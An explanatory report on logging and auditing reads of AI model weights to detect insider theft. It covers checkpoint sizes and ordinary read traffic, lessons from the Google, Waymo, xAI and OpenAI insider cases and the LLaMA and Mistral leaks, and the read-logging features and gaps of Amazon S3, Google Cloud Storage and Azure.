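# Access logs and audit trails for reads of AI model weights

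## What counts as a read of model weights, and why record it?

Access logs and audit trails for model weights are records of who or what has read the files that store a trained model. An AI developer needs them mainly to find out whether someone who works there has taken a copy. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so if no system recorded the read, there may be no sign of the theft.

An insider here is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the developer legitimately granted. Exfiltration means moving data out of the systems where the developer authorises it to be. An insider almost always has to read a model's weights before exfiltrating them, so a record of reads is a sensible place to look for evidence. But a read alone proves very little, because other people and machines read the same files all day for good reasons.

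### Weights, checkpoints and their size

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes them as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres and sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once the weights exist. Both models are old now, but a copy is worth stealing because training costs so much more than use.

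Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or retrain the model. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024) that the developer's monitoring of its own service then no longer matters, and that the new owner can use fine-tuning to remove any restraint that training put in. RAND knows of at least one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best of its day, and nobody could reverse either.

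A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training or fine-tuning. The saved files often hold more than the weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses to save and load checkpoints. A training job there saves the weights, a higher-precision copy of them, two running statistics for each weight that are needed to continue training, and records such as the step number and the position in the training data. Large jobs split each checkpoint into many files; *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) gives a range of hundreds to thousands.

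The size of the weights themselves follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Developers reduce the number of bits per parameter, a step called quantization, to make models cheaper to run. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) reports a saving of about 75% of disk space, matching the calculation. Published files are close to the calculated size but seldom match it exactly. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives 594 gigabytes (GB) for a trillion-parameter model in a 4-bit format, compared with a calculated 500 GB, probably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, takes 1.56 TB according to Willison (2026), or about 4.5 bits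 per parameter.

Training checkpoints depart much further from the formula. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster that spent months training a 102-billion-parameter model, reports that each checkpoint wrote 1,295 GB. The weights alone, at 16 bits, would come to 204 GB. At four bytes each per parameter, the higher-precision duplicate and the two statistics that Wan and colleagues list would take up 1,224 GB. That leaves too little room for a separate 16-bit copy, so the checkpoint perhaps held the weights only in the higher-precision form, from which anyone could make the smaller one. An alarm that triggers only when someone reads as much data as a whole checkpoint holds could therefore miss the theft of a usable model, which may be a sixth of that size.

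### What counts as a read

A read is any operation that delivers the contents of a weight file to a person, program or machine. Examples include downloading the file to a laptop, loading the model into a server's GPUs, and copying the file to a second storage region. Listing file names is not a read, and neither is using the model through its public interface, which returns text rather than weights.

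Partial reads also have to count. RAND warns that an interface that returns a single weight per call can deliver the whole model over enough calls, so the record must include small reads. Reads from a temporary copy count too. In Lablup's cluster, each machine kept recently loaded data in its own memory, and a restarted job sometimes read part of its data from there without a new request to the central storage. That is still a read by the definition above, but the storage system's log does not record it.

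A storage system receives many small read requests for what an engineer thinks of as a single load. Lablup measured an average of 440 kilobytes per read request. At that size, reading a 1,295 GB checkpoint once takes about three million requests.

### Who reads weights on an ordinary day

Training jobs read checkpoints to resume after a crash. Lablup estimated one abnormal termination every 56 hours, and its cluster went through 224 multi-machine training sessions in 73 days, about three a day. Each session began by loading its checkpoint and training data, which took 33 minutes on average. When a job failed, software could restart it automatically, typically after 11 minutes. The twelve chains of automatic retries that Lablup studied included 73 attempts, and each attempt may start loading the checkpoint again. Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected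 interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs.

Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, read weights whenever they start. *FlashBoot* (2026) lists the occasions: a first deployment, the return of a model that the operator had unloaded to free capacity, extra copies when demand rises, and replacements for failed machines. *InstantInfer* (2026) adds weight updates and configuration changes, either of which forces a full reload. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) points out that when a burst of demand starts one model on N servers, they read its weights N times. Fifty servers starting a 2 TB model would therefore read 100 TB in normal operation, perhaps within minutes.

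Then there is development work. Wan and colleagues counted how often, over six months, jobs on ByteDance's platform had to re-cut a checkpoint to fit a different arrangement of GPUs:

| Reason for re-cutting the checkpoint | Times in six months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (testing a model's quality) | 19,844 | 57% |
| Moving a model to another training stage, such as fine-tuning | 13,080 | 38% |
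| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 | 5% |

The total is about 190 a day. The actual number of reads is higher, because the total leaves out jobs that reload a checkpoint onto an unchanged arrangement, as most restarts after a crash probably do. ByteDance's older method also made extra copies. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, re-cut it and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint, which then needed its own protection.

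Interpretability researchers load weights to examine or alter a model's internal workings. Engineers reopen old checkpoints to find out where a training run went wrong. Replication and backup services copy whole checkpoints on a schedule. Their reads look the most like theft of all ordinary reads, because they are meant to put a complete second copy somewhere else.

In nearly every case above, a program reads the weights and a person at most starts the job. People do sometimes read weight files directly, as with Thiergart's laptops, and RAND's description of a modestly secured developer allows for researchers who copy weights to a separate server to work on them. Nearly all reads are probably legitimate and made by programs. This is an inference from how these systems work, since developers generally don't publish the split, but it is hard to see how it could be otherwise. At ByteDance's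 rate, one theft in a year would be one event among about 70,000, not counting reads by inference servers.

### What a useful record contains

RAND's most basic security level includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. On a platform where a few program accounts load checkpoints hundreds of times a day, those two facts narrow the search very little. Answering the question about the insider requires a record with roughly these fields.

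| Field | What it tells a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Person | Who caused the read |
| Service identity | Which program's or cluster's account made the request |
| Checkpoint | Which model and version, and so how much harm a copy could do |
| Time | When the read began and ended |
| Source machine | Whether the data went to a known GPU server or somewhere unexpected |
| Bytes delivered | Whether the reader received a fragment, one whole model or several |
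| Purpose or approval | Which job, ticket or sign-off explains the read |

The person is the hardest field to fill because most reads arrive under a service identity, an account that a program or cluster uses instead of a named person. When a researcher submits an evaluation, the request reaches storage under the cluster's account, while the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records the researcher's name. Attribution, or tying a recorded read to the person who caused it, therefore requires matching the storage and scheduler records through details they share, such as a job number or a machine and a time.

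That matching turns an access log into an audit trail. An access log is the raw record that a system writes about each request for data. An audit trail consists of access records that somebody has joined together and preserved so that a later reader can reconstruct who did what. RAND names the two as alternatives in a single requirement, and at its most basic level the distinction matters little, but it matters a great deal for an investigation. Suppose a researcher runs an approved evaluation of a 2 TB model on four machines, each of which loads a quarter of the weights. The access log holds several million lines under one service identity, while the audit trail holds a single entry that identifies the researcher, the checkpoint, the four machines, the half terabyte each one read, and the approval. If a fifth machine had also read the checkpoint in the same hour, its lines would look like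 all the others in the raw log but would stand out in the audit trail, because no job accounts for them.

### Three purposes of recording

Recording reads of model weights can deter a theft, detect one in time to act, or let the developer reconstruct one afterwards. A system built for one of these purposes may do badly at the others.

Access records deter only people who know about them. RAND therefore includes making employees aware that the developer monitors their interactions with weights among its measures against insiders. The deterrent effect is difficult to measure because logs don't show thefts that people considered but decided against.

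To act in time, a person or program has to notice an unusual read while the data is still inside the developer's systems. That leaves roughly as long as it takes to move the files out, so even a complete log doesn't help if nobody opens it until the following quarter. RAND asks for continuous automated checks for anomalies together with manual review.

Investigators can reconstruct an incident later, but they need complete records to do it. After a suspected theft, the developer has to establish which checkpoint was taken, whether the copy was complete, what safeguards that version had, and whom to notify. The developer cannot recover the weights, but even a late answer is useful if it would otherwise have to assume that every model was stolen. Investigators can also use a good record to clear people. If forty researchers could have read a checkpoint and the audit trail shows what each of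 them did, thirty-nine need not remain under suspicion.

### Observing a read and preventing one

An access-control system allows or blocks requests for a weight file. A log records the requests that succeed, but doesn't by itself prevent anyone from reading the file.

A calculation by Nevo helps show how access control and deterrence fit together. Suppose a developer gives 50 employees full read access and is 98% sure that any given one of them will not leak the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaks is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The 98% is an illustration, not a measurement, and Nevo thinks it generous. Access control reduces the number of people who could leak, and with 10 readers instead of 50, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%. Deterrence makes each person less likely to leak, and if knowing about the log raised the figure for all 50 from 98% to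 99.5%, the chance would fall to about 22%. Detection and reconstruction are not part of the calculation because they concern what happens after someone has decided to steal.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people who can read the weights. Some insisted on the low tens at most, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND avoids the dispute by proposing a different kind of access. Most work with a model does not require full read access to its weights, so a developer can have researchers send inputs and receive outputs through an interface that makes the weights difficult to copy. Direct reads then become rarer, which makes an unexplained one easier to notice.

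Logging also depends on access control because a log covers only the systems that write to it, and it may miss reads of a forgotten copy on a research server. RAND treats moving all copies onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems as a precondition for much of the rest of weight security. Until a developer has done that, an empty log shows only that nobody read the monitored copies.

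## What did the records show in past insider cases?

Court filings are the best public evidence of whether access records catch insiders, because companies seldom describe their own investigations in detail. Four cases involve employees: Linwei Ding at Google, Anthony Levandowski at the Google project that became the self-driving-car company Waymo, Xuechen Li at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. None of the four is a confirmed theft of model weights. In two other cases, weights from Meta and the French developer Mistral leaked through outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy.

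### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to read confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it, and the AI models that ran on it. Google restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose duties related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so he could take the files even though the access controls worked as designed.

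Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. They described Google's own AI chips, its GPU machines, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors did not list model weights among the stolen secrets. They had raised their count of files since the first indictment. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, although the FBI had searched the account two months earlier. Investigators can evidently still be working out how much an insider took long after they identify him. At trial the government presented evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages, according to the Department of Justice, and on 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

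While Ding was uploading files, Google logged employees' file transfers to outside storage services, badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication. Software and human analysts regularly checked the badge and login data for signs of malicious activity. None of this appears to have led Google to Ding during nearly a year of uploads. Prosecutors attribute the delay partly to his uploading reformatted copies of the text instead of the originals. A defender should therefore check whether its monitoring of outgoing data can detect sensitive content in a changed format. A record of the original read also helps, because the read comes before any conversion.

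Google did notice a later upload, which Ding made from China to a second personal account on about 2 December 2023. By 8 December a Google investigator was questioning him about it. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December Google learned from outside its systems that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then cut off his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

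An alert caught the last upload within six days, but Google found the main theft only in a later investigation, 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last one in that series. It could still find the evidence because it had kept the relevant logs for at least 19 months. Prosecutors don't explain why Google searched his history three weeks after the interview. If it had done so on 8 December, it could have checked his explanation against its own records while he still had network access and had not yet resigned.

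The case also shows that an accurate record can mislead. Surveillance footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at his American office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The badge system recorded the scans correctly, but they didn't show where Ding was. A storage log has the same weakness because it identifies only an account. A reviewer needs a second source, such as a camera or a device record, to be confident about who used the account.

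### Anthony Levandowski and Waymo

Levandowski was a senior engineer on Google's self-driving-car project from its early days and had legitimate access to its hardware designs. Waymo alleged in its February 2017 complaint against Uber that in December 2015 he had downloaded about 14,000 files (9.7 GB) from a design server to his work laptop and then attached an external storage device. He resigned in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving-truck company, which Uber agreed to buy that August.

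No alert seems to have stopped the download or prompted a review at the time. By Waymo's account, it began to investigate because several employees had left for Otto and because Uber had bought that new company so quickly. In December 2016, a parts supplier copied Waymo, apparently by mistake, on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that looked much like Waymo's own. Waymo reconstructed the download from records of the server and the laptop. It filed its complaint about 14 months after the download, so discovering the download took no longer than that.

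The records were good evidence that files had been copied, but much weaker evidence that they were later used. Uber denied that the files had reached its systems, and settled with Waymo in February 2018. Federal prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to one, concerning a document that tracked the project's progress. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Evidence of use matters less for model weights, because the developer loses control of the model as soon as a complete copy leaves its systems, even if nobody runs it.

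The download was also only 9.7 GB, about a sixtieth of the 594 GB that Willison gives for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer whose clusters read terabytes every hour would not notice it by volume. It stood out because one person had taken thousands of design files at once, shortly before leaving.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI sued Li in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company alleges that Li, one of its first engineers, took secrets about its Grok models in order to bring them to OpenAI. He had sold about $7 million of employee stock and resigned three days later. When xAI confronted him, it says, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks.

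These are one side's claims in a civil suit. xAI must have had some reason to suspect Li before it confronted him, but the stock sale, the resignation and the admission don't show which record made it suspicious, or how long after the copying. Li also allegedly tried to hide what he had done. An insider who does this could delete a log that exists only on a machine he controls, so the developer should check that such logs are also sent somewhere he cannot change them.

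### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan's case is different because prosecutors have charged him with secretly recording conversations, not with taking files. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations. He had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, and The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says he worked on the product team. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that the recorder was installed two days earlier and that Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings there.

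Alfozan had legitimate access to an internal AI tool that answered employees' questions about the company. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, the complaint alleges that he asked it about building addresses, the capacities and calendars of meeting rooms, and where executives and outside partners met. *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, dates these questions to between 17 August and 16 September and adds that he asked for the day's meetings in one room. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, says prosecutors later pointed to questions about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company, and to his access to a folder of documents about the Saudi government.

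Employees look up rooms and calendars all the time, so a reviewer who saw the first of these questions in August would have had little reason to act on it. The questions became evidence after someone found the device. OpenAI told the AP news agency that it identified the employee who had planted the device by using its own AI models to work out what it was and where it came from. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the room had no camera when he allegedly installed the recorder, though cameras elsewhere had filmed him nearby about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The FBI arrested him four days later.

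Discovery came two days after the alleged installation and 44 days after the first of the questions in the complaint. Neither figure shows how long the recording had been going on. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings from OpenAI, made throughout September, on his personal computer, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. If that is right, the data left the company as sound, and neither a storage log nor a check on network uploads from company machines would have recorded the loss.

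The government's account of Alfozan's purpose remains unsettled. In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at a hearing the following week, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and the court has scheduled the trial for January 2027. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory.

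OpenAI also said that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code or customer data. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) quotes the full statement, which begins with "at this time" and does not describe the records behind it. A complete audit trail of weight reads would let investigators account for every read that Alfozan caused, including those that jobs made for him under a service identity. If the trail was partial, they could say only that they had found nothing suspicious in the systems they could check. Outsiders cannot tell which of these OpenAI meant by "no indications".

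### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. About a week later someone posted the weights publicly on a file-sharing network. At 16 bits per parameter the largest model takes up about 130 GB, which a private individual can easily store and share.

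Meta could learn of the leak without an alert because the files were public, but identifying the leaker was harder. A download record can list every approved person who fetched the files and when, but if they all received identical files, the posted copy doesn't show whose download it came from. The record would rule out anyone who downloaded the model only after the leak, and perhaps those who fetched only some of the sizes that appeared online. If 500 people had downloaded it before the leak, that could still leave hundreds of names.

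Even a list with one name would not prove who the leaker was. A researcher might store the files on a server that a whole university department can read, pass them to a colleague, or lose them to a hacker. The developer does not hold the logs for those machines, so its download records end with the recipient. As far as is publicly known, Meta has not named the person who posted LLaMA.

A developer can narrow the list by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. The developer alters some of the weights in a different pattern for each copy, keeping the changes too small to affect how the model behaves, and records who received which pattern. In principle, ten binary marks are enough to tell 1,024 copies apart. The marks have to survive any changes the leaker makes to the file, including quantization, and they still only identify which copy leaked, not who leaked it.

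The Mistral case shows that a developer with few recipients can link a leak to one customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Some days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that it was a quantized and watermarked version of an older Mistral model. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer. He didn't say whether the watermark or some other source had led Mistral to that customer. LLaMA and miqu are probably the two leaks that RAND had in mind.

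Watermarking copies is less useful against a developer's own staff. Employees and jobs that read the same checkpoint from the same storage normally receive the same bytes, with no individual mark, so the developer has to rely on read records to trace a leaked copy to whoever read it.

### The cases nobody has found

As of December 2026, no insider theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and Levandowski took hardware designs. The public allegations against Li and Alfozan do not confirm a theft of weights. Meta's and Mistral's weights leaked after the companies had given them to outsiders.

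The absence of confirmed thefts of weights is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because of survivorship bias, which here means judging all thefts by the ones that somebody discovered and made public. Suppose there have been three thefts, each with a 20% chance of being discovered and made public. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be under 1%. Nobody knows the true percentage, so we can infer little from the absence of confirmed cases unless we already believe that developers detect most thefts and disclose them.

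The filter also means that the typical delay in these cases is probably shorter than the typical delay among all thefts. A theft that nobody ever finds has no delay to measure, and a recent theft can be in the sample only if someone found it quickly. For example, a theft on 1 January 2026 that stayed hidden as long as Ding's first upload would come to light in August 2027.

These cases may give a distorted impression of how thefts come to light. Ding pitched a start-up to investors and Levandowski founded a company that a competitor bought, and this public activity helped prompt the searches that found their copying. If someone sold a copy privately and stayed in the job, the employer would have no such reason to search, and the access records might be the only evidence. In none of these cases did a routine review of weight reads catch anyone.

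The cases support checking a person's past reads whenever they give notice, since Ding, Levandowski and Li all resigned around the time of the events in question. In Levandowski's case, such a check could have found the download after about six weeks instead of up to 14 months. It would have helped little in Ding's case, because he resigned only three days before Google found the uploads, and not at all in Alfozan's, because he was still employed when OpenAI found the recorder.

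| Case | What left | Legitimate access | What exposed it | Delay | Alert or later investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted) | More than 1,000 files on chips and data-centre software | Entitled to read the files for his job | Search of his network history, after news of his start-up | 587 days from first upload | Alert for the last upload; investigation for the rest |
| Levandowski, Waymo (pleaded guilty to one count) | About 14,000 hardware design files, by Waymo's account | Senior engineer on the project | Server and laptop records, after colleagues left and Uber bought Otto | At most about 14 months | Investigation |
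| Li, xAI (civil allegations) | Secrets about Grok | One of the first engineers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged, pleaded not guilty) | Recordings of meetings | Offices and internal AI tool, but not the executive room | Staff found the recorder; cameras and the tool's records followed | 2 days from alleged installation; 44 from first cited question | Physical discovery, then investigation |
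| LLaMA, Meta | Weights of four models | Approved researchers could download them | Public posting | About a week after the announcement | Neither; the leak was public |
| "miqu", Mistral | Quantized weights of an older model | Early-access customer | Public posting | Unknown for the copying; days from posting to confirmation | Neither; the leak was public |

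## What does cloud storage record when a checkpoint is read?

Object storage is cloud storage that holds files as objects in named containers called buckets. To read a file, a program sends a web request with the file's name, and the service returns the contents. Programs usually fetch a large file through many requests, each for a different range of bytes, so that they can download several ranges at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all record every such request, but only after the customer turns on logging.

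By default the customer gets only a log of administrative actions, such as creating a bucket or changing who may use it. That log can show who gave an employee permission to read a checkpoint, but not whether the employee read it.

### Amazon S3

Amazon's object storage, S3, can record reads in two separate logs. One comes from CloudTrail, a service that records activity in a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. CloudTrail calls reads and writes of individual objects "data events" and does not log them by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Data events also never appear in Event history, the 90-day list of activity that administrators see in the console, so Event history can't show whether anyone read a checkpoint. To find reads, the customer has to create a trail, which continuously saves chosen events as files in an S3 bucket, and then search those files.

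Each CloudTrail record contains the identity behind the request, the role it was using, whether the login used multi-factor authentication, the operation, the source address and the object's name. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, records typically arrive within five minutes. The guide is unclear about whether they include the number of bytes transferred. It lists this figure among the details that data events do not capture, but adds that it may be available for some operations, including downloads, and uses it in a sample query. A developer should check a few of its own records for the figure before relying on it.

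S3's other log, the server access log, describes each web request to a bucket, including the bytes sent and the object's full size. It contains less about the requester's identity. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* notes that it lacks the multi-factor authentication status and the chain of roles through which a person obtained access. Amazon delivers these logs to a bucket for free, and the customer pays only for storage.

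The server access log is also slower and less reliable. Most records arrive within a few hours, but AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that a record may arrive much later, twice or never, and that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Some requests may go unrecorded for about an hour after someone enables the log. Long delays seem rare. A summary on sysdesign-wiki reports that the review site Yelp found that less than 0.001% of its records arrived more than two days late, although some took nine days. That figure doesn't include records that never arrived.

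AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail for object-level actions. That seems right for model weights, because CloudTrail's five-minute delay leaves some chance of acting on a theft, while the server access log's delay of several hours leaves very little. The server access log is still worth keeping as an inexpensive cross-check. If it shows 6 TB leaving a bucket in a day and the CloudTrail records account for only 4 TB, something is wrong with the trail.

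One likely cause of a missing read record is that the trail covers too few resource types. AWS's *Logging data events* lists S3 objects, S3 access points and S3 Express One Zone, a faster storage class, as separate types. An access point is an additional named entrance to a bucket, with its own permissions. A defender should check that the trail includes every type through which someone can reach the weights.

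### Google Cloud Storage

Google's equivalent is the Data Access audit log. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says it is off by default for every service except the BigQuery database, because the logs can be quite large. Administrators enable it for each service and type of access. The DATA_READ type covers downloads and copies, but also requests that only list files or fetch their metadata, so a reviewer has to filter by operation to find requests that read a file's contents.

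The records show who requested which object, when, and from where. The fields described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* do not include the number of bytes delivered. Google's older usage logs, a separate feature, do record that number.

Google lets a program attach up to four labels of its own to a request and copies them into the audit record. Google's examples include a job number, a user, a ticket and a written justification. If the developer's job scheduler adds the job number and the researcher's name to each request, an investigator can read them in the storage record instead of having to match it with another log. But the program making the request supplies the labels, so a reviewer should check them against the scheduler's own records.

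There are gaps that a defender needs to check:

- Google does not log access to public objects.
- When someone downloads a file through a logged-in browser outside Google's console, the record omits the person's email address and network address. Google suggests usage logs for such cases. A developer could also stop people from downloading weights through a browser at all.
- Administrators can exempt named users from logging. Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity*, from a company that sells monitoring software, advises checking that the list of exemptions is empty.

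### Azure Blob Storage

Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage can record requests in resource logs, but an administrator first has to create a diagnostic setting that specifies which kinds of request to record and where to send the records. Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software, tells reviewers to confirm that each storage account has such a setting, with the StorageRead category included and an appropriate destination.

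Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists unusually detailed log fields. A record can contain the time, the object's path, the caller's address, the size of the response and the exact range of bytes requested. An investigator can use the byte ranges to work out whether someone fetched a whole file or fetched the same part many times.

How well the record identifies a person depends on how that person logged in. It can contain a name such as someone@contoso.com if they used an ordinary company login, but only a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the storage account's shared key if they used that key. The hash is the same for everybody who holds the key, so a developer that wants to trace reads to individuals should disable shared keys on accounts that hold weights.

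Azure also automatically counts the bytes each storage account sends out per minute. The count doesn't identify a person or a file, but it can reveal missing log records, because the logged reads should add up to roughly the same total.

| Log | On by default? | When records arrive | Charge | Bytes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3, CloudTrail data events | No | Typically within 5 minutes | $0.10 per 100,000 records, plus storage | For some operations, including downloads |
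| S3, server access logs | No | Usually within hours; some may never arrive | Storage only, when sent to a bucket | Yes |
| Google, Data Access logs | No | No time stated | Charges may apply above a free allotment | Not among the fields described |
| Azure, resource logs | No | No time stated | A charge for exporting records | Yes |

### One record, field by field

AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* prints a complete sample of a server access record. The names and numbers are invented and the file is a quarterly report, but a request for a weight file would produce the same fields. These are the ones that matter most to an investigator:

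| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| request_time | 2026-04-29, 14:32:16 UTC | When S3 received the request |
| requester | role/DataAnalystRole, in account 123456789012 | The identity that made the request |
| remote_ip | 203.0.113.45 | The apparent network address of the machine |
| source_region | us-east-1 | The Amazon region the request came from |
| operation | REST.GET.OBJECT | A download, not a listing or an upload |
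| key_name | reports/2026/quarterly-summary.parquet | The object |
| http_status | 200 | The request succeeded and S3 sent the whole object |
| bytes_sent_size | 1,048,576 | How much S3 delivered |
| object_size | 1,048,576 | How large the object is |
| total_duration | 45 milliseconds | How long the request took |
| user_agent | aws-sdk-java/2.20.0 | The software that made the request, by its own description |
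| authentication_type | AuthHeader | An ordinary signed request, not a signed link |
| request_id | 3E57427F33A59F07 | A unique number for the request |

The number of bytes sent matches the object size, so the requester received the complete object. A request that fetched 8 MiB of a 4 GB weight file would have status 206 (partial content), with 8,388,608 bytes sent and an object size of 4 billion bytes.

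The identity is less helpful because DataAnalystRole is a set of permissions that many people or programs may be able to use. It narrows the search but may not identify who made the request. An older post on AWS's security blog shows a better arrangement, in which the requester field contains a role followed by bob@example.com because the company's login system put the employee's address into the session name. A developer can require this whenever a person takes on a role that can read weights. It doesn't help when a shared cluster account makes the request for Bob.

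The recorded network address may not identify the machine that read the checkpoint. AWS warns that proxies and firewalls may hide the real address, so a thousand machines behind one gateway can appear as a single address. The region field is empty for addresses outside Amazon and for some private connections that a company might use every day, so an empty field doesn't reliably indicate an outside read.

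### From 238,000 requests to one read

Suppose that a checkpoint's files total 2 TB and that a program reads them in ranges of 8 MiB:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 8,388,608 bytes ≈ 238,419 requests

CloudTrail writes a record for each request, and AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so logging the full read costs about 24 cents. Splitting the checkpoint into 500 equal files hardly changes the cost, because it only adds a shorter range at the end of each file, bringing the total to 238,500 requests. Reading in smaller ranges raises the cost far more. At the 440 kilobytes per request that Lablup measured on its cluster, the same read would take about 4.5 million requests and cost $4.55 to log.

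| | One machine reads the checkpoint | 1,000 machines each read it |
|---|---|---|
| Data delivered | 2 TB | 2,000 TB |
| Records | 238,419 | 238,419,000 |
| CloudTrail charge | $0.24 | $238 |
| Size of the log at 1.1 KB per record | 0.26 GB | 262 GB |

The figure in the last row is based on the approximate length of Amazon's sample record. Compression would reduce the figure considerably, since Amazon's pricing examples assume that log files expand five to ten times when unzipped.

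These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. If all of the roughly 190 re-cuts a day that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance read a 2 TB checkpoint in this way, a year of records would cost about $16,500. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave reads of weights unlogged. It matters more when deciding whether to log everything, because training data may consist of billions of small files that nobody needs to trace individually. ramimac.me's *A Guide to S3 Logging* objects to the common advice to turn on every log, because that advice ignores the cost and the work of making the records useful. CloudTrail can limit logging to chosen buckets, or to objects whose names start with a given prefix. Logging whole buckets is safer for weights, since a rule based on names misses any checkpoint that someone saves under a new name.

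No reviewer can use 238,419 separate lines, so software has to turn them back into one read of one checkpoint. It can do so in four steps:

1. Select successful reads from the buckets that hold weights.
2. Match each object's name to a checkpoint, using either the folder in the name or a list of the files in each checkpoint.
3. Group the records by identity, session, source address and checkpoint, and begin a new group after a long pause, such as 30 minutes.
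4. Add up the bytes, count the different files, and compare both with the checkpoint's true size.

The result might be a single entry showing that one identity, on one machine, read all 500 files and all 2.0 TB of checkpoint X between 14:05 and 14:50. AWS's sample query is similar but totals gigabytes by identity and bucket, so it would merge the reads of two checkpoints in the same bucket.

The totals can be wrong for several reasons. CloudTrail does not put its records in order, as AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* notes, so the software has to sort them by time. A read shortly before midnight may appear in the next day's files. Server access logs occasionally contain the same record twice, which the request number helps to catch. Programs also repeat requests that fail halfway, so a complete read can add up to more than 100% of the checkpoint. Even a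 total of 100% does not prove that the whole checkpoint was copied, because fetching one range a hundred times adds as many bytes as fetching a hundred different ranges of the same size. Azure's logged byte ranges show whether every part was read, but S3's server access log does not record them.

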